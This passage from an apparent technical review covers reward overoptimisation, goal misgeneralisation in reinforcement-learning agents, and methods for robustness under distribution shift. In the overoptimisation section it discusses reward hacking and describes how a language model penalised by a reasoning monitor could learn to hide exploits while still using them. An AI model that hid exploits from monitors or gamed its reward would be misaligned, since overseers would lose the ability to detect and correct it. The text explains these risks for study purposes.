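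A limit on distance works best when the score's worst errors concern unusual outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small numerical example. One proxy overrated poor outputs that were initially rare. Best-of-n sampling first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10, so stopping at the peak would have more than doubled the reward. A second proxy overrated an output that was already common. The true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to optimise at all.

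One method in the same example could change the system only slightly, by adjusting a single setting within fixed bounds. It avoided the collapse with the first proxy and finished at 0.60, but with the second it could still reduce the true reward to about 0.04.

A KL limit can also fail if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². A system could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce an output that the score overrates by at least a million. This would raise its average score by about 1,000 without making its outputs any better. The KL divergence would be at most

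0.001 × ln(1,000,000²) ≈ 0.028

which is less than that of choosing the better of two answers. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average score through error by no more than 0.24. Kwa and colleagues made this argument in 2024, although the language reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails. A developer can remove this particular danger by capping the score, but the cap won't correct the score's smaller errors.

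Other measures of distance give stronger guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues study proxies that correlate with the true reward under the original system but may stop doing so after optimisation. They propose limiting the χ² divergence, which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the original system's outputs. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than KL does. If the original correlation is r, and both gains are in standard deviations of the original outputs, then

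true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The inequality comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated part can add at most the square-root term to the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward.

For best-of-n sampling with a normally distributed proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with the true score, this guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations when choosing from 4 answers and 0.05 when choosing from 20. With 30 answers, it guarantees no improvement. The true gain could be much larger, but a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary outputs does not guarantee it.

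### When to stop, and whose score to trust

Stopping early works only if somebody can tell when performance on the real task peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show this. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping a molecule generator when the control scores stop rising. That requires holding back data for a control classifier, which weakens the main one, and the datasets in their study were already small. A few laboratory measurements during the search would be more reliable, because they don't share the classifiers' errors.

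Another option is to optimise against several models at once and distrust candidates on which they disagree. For example, five models might score a familiar molecule at 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and a strange one at 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The strange molecule has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.76, but a search that used each molecule's lowest score would rank the familiar one higher, at 0.7 against 0.3.

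Earlier studies that Aouad and colleagues cite found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. Like other ensembles, they fail when all the models make the same mistake. This seems to have happened in Langevin and colleagues' study, where some molecules satisfied all three classifiers but were chemically unreasonable.

Developers can also penalise an exploit once they know about it, but the penalty is another imperfect score. Suppose a monitor looks for exploits in a language model's written reasoning, and training penalises the model whenever the monitor finds one. The model could learn to stop mentioning exploits while still using them. Google avoids training its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon directly against such monitors so that they stay useful, according to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

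## When does an agent keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. This can happen when two goals require the same behaviour in the training levels, because the reward then doesn't favour either one. In a new setting where the two goals require different behaviour, the agent may use the skill it gained in training to pursue the unintended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

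An agent with a misgeneralised goal keeps its skill, unlike the simulated walking robot, which lost its skill when its torso became heavier. Such an agent scores badly even on the reward used to train it, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty score does well on its reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, by reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same moves.

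When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. It missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin may have influenced its path slightly.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and larger shares increased this further. The original levels varied a great deal in layout and difficulty, but not in coin placement, the one feature that separated the two aims.

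In another experiment, the two aims differed slightly even in training. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which could open one chest. Only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although at least half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

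To distinguish a wrong aim from lost skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats the path as an attempt to earn some reward R, and the other as the output of a fixed rule d that has no aim:

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of P(R) × P(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of P(d) × P(τ | d)

By their definition, a goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward but p_agent is higher than p_device on average. They tested this in a small grid. The calculated probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was more than 99.9% for one that walked to where its target used to be, and 6.7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

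Language models can fail in a similar way without any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's model Gopher worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher often still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" Every example was consistent both with asking only for missing information and with always asking something before answering.

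### Which aim does the agent learn?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended aim when it is easier to learn than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. Collecting keys fits this explanation, since the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests. But it is hard to predict which aim will be easier to learn. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

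In a newer study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in small mazes. Some learned to find one object, and others learned one and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs. The agents mostly followed shape rather than colour, and they especially favoured crosses. The two studies used different networks and images, so neither result is a general rule about colour and shape.

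Agents also kept some preference for features of their first target after learning a second, even when the two targets shared no features. If both targets were red, the agent favoured red more and the second target's shape less than it otherwise would have. A developer who looks only at the final stage of training could therefore miss the source of an unintended goal. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single network design, though the general patterns held across many combinations of targets.

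### Choosing levels by regret

A developer who knew which wrong aim to expect could add levels that separate it from the right one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to find such levels without knowing the wrong aim. It uses regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level:

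regret = best achievable reward in the level − the agent's reward in the level

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there averages 0.99. Ordinary training tries to maximise this average but rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop 0.01 below perfect. But in the other 1% of mazes, the mouse gets no reward when it could have got 1, so its regret is 1.

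Minimax-regret training is designed to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible. A second program looks for levels where the agent has high regret and gives it more practice on them. If that program samples 10,000 mazes, about 100 will have the cheese away from the corner, and it will keep those. As the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret in those mazes falls and the program looks for other weaknesses.

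Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works in an idealised case. If an agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. Ordinary training does not guarantee this when the share of levels that separate the two aims is ε or less.

Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well, because some mazes are impossible. A mouse walled off from the cheese gets no reward, but its regret is also zero because no mouse could do better. When the researchers chose levels this way, about 80% of the mazes the program kept under most training mixes were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary mazes.

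Their main experiments used three tasks in small grid mazes:

- The cheese was usually in the corner, and the unintended aim was to go to the corner.
- The cheese was usually on a dish, and the unintended aim was to go to the dish.
- The maze usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the unintended aim was to collect keys. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

They varied the share of training levels that separated the two aims from 0.001% to 10%, also tried 0% and 100%, and then tested the agents only on levels that separated the aims. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in the corner and key tasks and about 1% in the dish task, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun may not be enough in other tasks.

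In the corner task, having 1% of the original levels separate the aims was enough for every version of regret-based training. The most powerful version also made small edits to high-regret levels to produce more like them, and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It did well in all three tasks even at 0.001%.

Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish task, the researchers ran ordinary training for up to 7.5 times the standard time. This eventually helped when 0.1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, but at lower percentages it still did worse than most regret-based versions trained for the standard time.

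### Where regret-based training still fails

Outside simple mazes, developers seldom know the best achievable reward, so they must estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the highest reward the agent had obtained in the level. With this estimate, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Chests are scarce in the levels that separate the aims, so an agent rarely does well there by luck. If its best result is poor, the estimated regret is low, and the program passes over the levels the agent most needs.

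The method also can't select levels that never occur, so when none of the original levels distinguished between the goals, it worked only if the edits could create some that did, for instance by moving the cheese. Some agents that did well on average still failed to go to the cheese in certain places in the maze.

The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels and that the agent can practise on them. A simulator makes practice easy, but the reward may be least reliable in situations its designers hadn't thought about. If the reward is wrong there, more practice could train the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

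The experiments also made some of the unintended aims easy to learn. In the dish task, the network's input repeated the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When both appeared once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Does "goal" mean more than "shortcut"?

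A sceptic could say that none of these small agents has a goal. The CoinRun network learned that moving right predicts reward, much as the network that sorted stars and moons learned position instead of shape. On this view, the word "goal" adds only a suggestion of intention. Researchers in the field accept much of this comparison. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a goal inside the network, and they note that an image classifier relying on a shortcut can also meet it.

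They reply that an agent that has lost its skill may crash or get stuck, but one that keeps it can do harm that would be unlikely by accident. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did worse than if it had moved at random.

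Failures of skill and failures of goal can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A better model should help if the agent fails because it predicts the effects of its actions badly, but could make things worse if the agent has learned the wrong reward, by helping it pursue that reward.

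These are good reasons to separate lost skill from misdirected skill, but they don't show that the agent represents a goal. A shortcut combined with good navigation could produce the same results. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests a more useful test, which is to attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances.

By that test, the evidence from behaviour is mixed. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from

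P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had not required this. But Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour by adding a value for each object's colour to a value for its shape, and a sceptic would call these values learned features.

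Other agents are harder to describe with one goal. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic estimated the highest reward when the agent was beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials, so the two parts had learned different things. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, often with no clear explanation for which goal they chose.

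### Looking inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. It had been trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close.

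Halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of numbers) that tracked the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better.

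The network seems to store a target that its route-finding can use, and researchers can change that target without retraining, which is more than the word "shortcut" usually suggests. However, the target they located most clearly was the cheese, the intended goal. The evidence for the corner is weaker, because adding one pattern of activity made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting the same pattern didn't make the agent less likely to.

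*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor a network's internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Even if that is right, experiments could test some of the disagreement. In CoinRun, researchers could build levels where the agent must go a long way left before it can reach the right-hand end. An agent that has only learned to move right should get stuck, while one aiming for the end should turn back. In the mazes, they could look for a stored position of the corner, change it, and see whether the agent reaches the new position as skilfully as before.

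## Which training methods make specialised models more robust?

No training method can prepare a model for every shift, so each one relies on some knowledge of how the new data will differ. A developer may have unlabelled images from a new hospital, know which shortcut the model is likely to use, or know only that the training data came from several places. Any method has to outperform ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average loss. That has proved difficult, especially when the developer knows little about the shift.

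### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting needs a sample of inputs from the new setting, but no labels for them. It multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio that conformal prediction uses under covariate shift:

weighted loss = average of w(x) × loss, where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues explain in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that minimising the weighted loss on the old data is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on a reweighted population, which is the new population if the weights are right.

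Reweighting training data works only if the old data overlap with the new. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training patients, 10 of them over 80, and wants to use its model where half the patients are over 80. Each older patient gets a weight of 50 and each younger one about 0.5. The 10 older patients then supply half the total weight, and the estimated loss is about as noisy as an estimate from 40 equally weighted patients. If the training data contained nobody over 80, no choice of weights would help.

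Giving some examples more weight also has little effect on a large network that fits every training example. Its loss on each one is already close to zero, so multiplying some of those losses by 50 changes almost nothing.

### Protecting groups the developer can name

A developer may know where a shortcut fails without knowing how common those cases will be. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

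training objective = the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

One training method keeps a weight for each group of training examples and raises it when the model's loss on that group is high. Minimax-regret training applies a similar worst-case idea to game levels.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often failed with standard settings. On the CelebA portraits, networks trained with and without it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new pictures. A network that has memorised the few blond men in its training set has no training loss left for the method to reduce. For group DRO to work, the researchers had to stop training early or penalise large weights much more heavily than usual. With the heavier penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training.

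Simply giving rare groups more weight was less reliable than group DRO. It worked nearly as well on the two image datasets. But on MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence contradicts another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it may offer little protection against a shortcut that nobody has identified. KataGo's adversarial training had a similar weakness, since it left the program vulnerable to variations on known attacks.

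### Retraining only the last layer

Another method takes less compute because it retrains only the network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds, then replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for networks that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background. The networks had learned what the birds looked like but gave the background too much weight in their final decision.

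The remedy is to discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. In the earlier X-ray example, the best classifier for the first hospital gave the shadow a weight of 1.73 and the printed marker 2.94. On balanced images, the marker would predict nothing, so its weight would fall to zero while the shadow's stayed the same.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets.

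| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | gender, when predicting hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | words such as "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | mentions of groups such as Muslims or women | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

These gains come with some loss of average accuracy on the original mix of groups. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue for most of those pictures.

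*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the developer still has to find examples that break the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods also use group labels, at least to choose their settings.

The useful feature must also reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard it earlier. They improved worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer. The risk seems greatest when an easy shortcut predicts the label perfectly. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the label. Retraining the last layer could not fully recover the difference between cars and trucks.

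### Learning from several sources

If developers can't name the shortcut, they can look for relationships that hold in all their sources of data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best at every source. Suppose the X-ray marker matches the label 95% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another. Its ideal weight is 2.94 at the first and 1.39 at the second, while the shadow's is 1.73 at both. A single classifier can be optimal at both hospitals only if the features leave out the marker. If the marker were equally reliable at both, however, IRM wouldn't rule it out.

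The apparent advantage of such methods largely disappeared when *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them with ordinary training under equal conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, covers seven image collections, each with several sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with ordinary training and eight alternatives, each time holding out one source for testing. No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training sources, ordinary training scored 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%.

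Earlier papers may have reported larger gains because they compared their methods with weak versions of ordinary training. For their ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, tuned it carefully and varied the training images with random crops and colour changes. This scored 67.5% on Office-Home, one of the collections, compared with 65.5% for the best published method.

How developers choose a method's settings can determine whether it beats ordinary training. In one collection of handwritten digits, models can use colour as a shortcut, but its reliability changes between sources. With settings chosen on familiar sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen on labelled images from the test source, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a better solution, but a developer without labels from the new source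 would not have known which version to keep.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason for the weak results. Most of these methods add a penalty to the training loss, and reducing that penalty may lower accuracy on the training data, which can then lower accuracy everywhere.

Results from 2026 are slightly better. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound, training 7,402 networks. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal, which is fair for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. But for diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. The best method in both cases was MOOSA, which also learns to reconstruct one type of input from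 another. In every test with several training sources, its average was between 1 and 8 points higher than that of ordinary training.

Other methods were less consistent. MBCD did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but came last on motor faults. Even MOOSA closed only a small part of the gap to a network trained directly on the new motor conditions, which scored 99.9%.

These methods improve large pretrained models' scores on the standard tests less. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave classifiers information about each image's source, such as the words "a pencil sketch". This usually beat ordinary training on pooled data, but the gain was marginal for the largest models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the benchmarks are no longer hard enough for large pretrained models, possibly because the pretraining data included similar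 images.

### Does fine-tuning lose what pretraining gained?

A model pretrained on broad data may already have features that work in settings missing from a developer's small dataset, but it often needs further training to be useful. *Medical SAM3* (2026) fine-tuned a general model that outlines whatever object a user names. Outlines are usually scored with Dice, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. Fine-tuning raised the Dice score from 0.248 to 0.558 for blood vessels in one retinal collection and from 0.689 to 0.882 for glands in tissue.

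Those tests used held-out images from the training collections. Fine-tuning can make a model perform worse on less familiar images, and *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) warns that this risk is greatest when developers fine-tune the whole network.

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation called feature distortion. For example, a pretrained feature might equal a + b, where a is the strength of a tumour's signal on an old scanner and b is its strength on a new one. Each image comes from one scanner, so either a or b is zero. The correct output is twice the signal, and all the training images come from the old scanner.

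If the developer adds an output weight, starting at 0, and trains all the weights together in small steps, the output weight rises to about 1.25 and the weight on a rises from 1 to about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model is right on the old scanner. But no training image affects the weight on b, which stays at 1, so the model's output on the new scanner is only about 1.25 times the signal.

Training only the output weight would have set it to 2, which is right for both scanners. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommended training the last layer first and then the whole network. The error is already small when the second stage begins, so the pretrained features change less. This method helps only if those features are good. If the pretrained feature had ignored b, training the last layer first would not have helped on the new scanner.

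WiSE-FT, another remedy, averages the network's weights before and after fine-tuning:

combined weight = (1 − α) × pretrained weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.8 becomes 0.5. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. The method works best when the pretrained model can already do the task reasonably well, and the best α may depend on the shift.

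### Adapting MedSAM to skin images

Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, tested six ways of adapting MedSAM, a model trained on more than a million medical images to outline a structure after a user draws a box around it. They fine-tuned it on photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on held-out photographs, skin photographs from another source, breast ultrasound images and mammograms.

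The table shows the average change in Dice compared with the original MedSAM. LoRA freezes the network and trains small add-on matrices. The encoder processes the image, and the decoder draws the outline. Prompt tuning adds trainable inputs to a frozen encoder and, in this study, also trains the decoder.

| What the researchers trained | Familiar skin images | Other skin images | Breast images |
|---|---|---|---|
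| Encoder and decoder, in full | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| LoRA in both | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| LoRA in the encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Prompt tuning, at the encoder's input | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| Prompt tuning, at every encoder block | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |

No method improved on the original model for breast images, and changing fewer parameters did not prevent the damage. LoRA in both parts of the model adjusted only 4.4 million parameters, compared with 93.7 million for full fine-tuning, yet its performance fell far more. The comparison is not entirely fair, because full fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times lower, which may have kept the model closer to the original.

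Changes in the decoder seem to matter most. The more closely a model's decoder representations matched those of the original model, the better the model did on breast images, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.76. For the encoder, the correlation was only 0.09. Many of these measurements share the same images and models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would.

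Training with inaccurate boxes also helped on skin images. When Haralovic and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by random amounts, all six methods beat the original MedSAM on both skin collections, but most did even worse on breast images. A dermatology clinic would probably accept the worse breast results, since it doesn't need to outline breast tumours.

### When more training data makes the model worse

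More data can also make a model too specialised if the relation between inputs and answers later changes. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out exactly when this happens in ridge regression. This method predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, choosing the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

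The second term pulls the weights towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. Let β be the true weights in the training data and β′ the true weights in the new setting. Assume that the features are independent and vary equally. With no training data, the model predicts zero, and its error beyond unavoidable noise is |β′|². With unlimited data, it learns β exactly, and the error is |β − β′|². More data therefore helps only if

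β · β′ > |β|² / 2

With a single feature, this means the feature must keep more than half its original effect. If its weight falls from 1 to 0.8, unlimited data reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.04. If the weight falls to 0.4, unlimited data increases the error from 0.16 to 0.36. When λ is tuned for the training distribution, the error either only rises or only falls as data are added, and label noise does not affect the threshold.

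A model needs more data to learn the effects of features that vary much less than others. If those effects are the ones that change, more data can first improve the model and then make it worse. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar patterns in small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples, and in simple image classifiers.

For example, if a hospital has changed its definition of a disease, training its model on ten more years of old records could make the model worse under the new definition, even though a test on old records would show an improvement.

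### Training models to ignore the scanner

Developers can do more to make a model robust when they know exactly which differences between inputs are irrelevant. For instance, if a laboratory scans the same slide on several machines, the tissue is identical, so the diagnosis should not change.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict a lung-cancer mutation from specimens scanned on several scanners. They added a loss that pulled together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and pushed apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. They then measured how much the predictions for each specimen varied across six scanners, as a fraction of the average prediction. This variation fell from 0.389 to 0.121 with Phikon's embeddings, but only from 0.450 to 0.414 with Prov-GigaPath's.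 AUC rose slightly for all five pathology models tested. The test specimens were new, but they were scanned on the same scanners used in training.

Two newer methods change the pathology model itself, so the benefit carries over to other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used tissue prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines. The model is given an image of a small patch of tissue from one combination of stain and scanner, and must find the same patch among 900 images from another combination. Because all 900 share a stain and scanner, recognising those doesn't help it find the match.

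*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* does not disclose its method but reports similar results. The table gives the average Robustness Index before and after each kind of fine-tuning, for five models that both papers tested.

| Model | Undisclosed method | Matching patches |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.470 → 0.836 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.759 → 0.908 |
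| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.757 → 0.907 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.800 → 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.861 → 0.909 |

The patch-matching figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same index to decide which saved version of each model to keep. A separate test avoids this problem. The models had to find a matching patch among 256, on combinations that included a scanner or stain left out of training. When only the scanner differed, their success rate rose from 75–98% to at least 99%. When only the stain differed, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

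Gains on practical tasks were much smaller. Across the ten models in the undisclosed study, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose only from 0.398 to 0.411. The original models may already have done these tasks about as well as the data allow, or the tests may not depend much on the scanner.

### Building in known physics

Physical laws are particularly reliable prior knowledge because they stay the same when the inputs change. Developers can build these laws into a model's design or loss function, or choose training data that show them clearly, according to *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026).

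Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tested this on models that replace slow parts of a climate simulation. Such models must work in a future climate that nobody has observed, so the researchers used a change of season as a substitute. They trained models on one season, tested them on the others, and calculated

relative error = error of a model trained on another season / error of the same design trained on the test season

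This is close to the test-to-test comparison described earlier. The errors of 336 networks generally grew as the seasons became less alike.

For sunlight and heat radiation reaching the ground, they also built a small physical model with only 38 adjustable numbers. It treats clear and cloudy skies separately and uses standard formulas, such as the law linking temperature to emitted heat. When trained on data from June to August, it had a much lower relative error in other seasons than any of the neural networks. *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, a poster by Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner, reports that the physical model outperformed large networks on unfamiliar data.

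However, a model with a low relative error can still make worse predictions. If a network's error rises from 2 to 3 and the physical model's from 5 to 5.5, the physical model is more robust but still less accurate. On familiar data, the 38-number model was clearly the least accurate. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) found a similar trade-off, in which a large pretrained model was the most accurate on familiar data but simpler networks were more stable in relative terms.

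Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tried a compromise that worked fairly well. They kept the division into clear and cloudy skies but replaced the fixed formulas with small neural networks, each given only the relevant inputs. It was more robust than the other networks and much more accurate on familiar data than the physical model. Somebody still had to know which divisions and inputs mattered, which is much harder for a chest X-ray than for sunlight.

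### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model after deployment, using unlabelled inputs as they arrive. One common method updates the averages that a network uses to put its features on a standard scale, which can correct for a scanner that makes every image brighter. Another adjusts some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident, by reducing their entropy:

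entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Minimising entropy can reinforce mistakes because it makes predictions more confident whether or not they are correct. If a model wrongly gives "healthy" a probability of 70%, raising it to 99% reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.06, so the objective improves even though the prediction is still wrong. The risk is greatest where a shortcut already makes the model confidently wrong, as with the blond men in CelebA. If the model keeps adapting to its own predictions, the errors can build up.

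Updating the averages can also cause errors when the mix of patients changes rather than the scanner. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, and the model classifies anyone above 1 as ill. If 10% of the training patients were ill, the overall average was 0.2. In a ward where 90% are ill, it is 1.8. The method subtracts the difference of 1.6 as if the scanner had caused it, so a typical ill patient now scores 0.4 and the model classifies them as healthy. An operator can limit these errors by adapting only a few weights, regularly resetting the model to its original state and checking the results on a small labelled sample.

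The table sets out what each method needs and where it fails.

| Method | Information needed | Shift it addresses | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs from the new setting | Covariate shift | Old data don't cover the new inputs, or the network fits every example |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | A new mix of known groups | Network memorises small groups; shortcuts nobody named |
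| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set with balanced groups | A known shortcut that stops working | Useful feature is lost before the last layer |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Labelled data from several sources | Shortcuts that vary between sources | Shortcut is equally reliable at every source; settings are hard to choose |
| Last layer first, or weight averaging | A good pretrained model | New inputs that pretraining prepared the model for | Pretrained features don't suit the new inputs |
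| Matching images across scanners | The same tissue under different conditions | New scanners and stains | Calibration can worsen; differences between patients remain |
| Physical constraints | Laws or divisions that stay the same | Covariate shift | Model is too simple to be accurate |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs during use | Changes in how inputs look | Reinforces confident errors; mistakes new patients for a new scanner |
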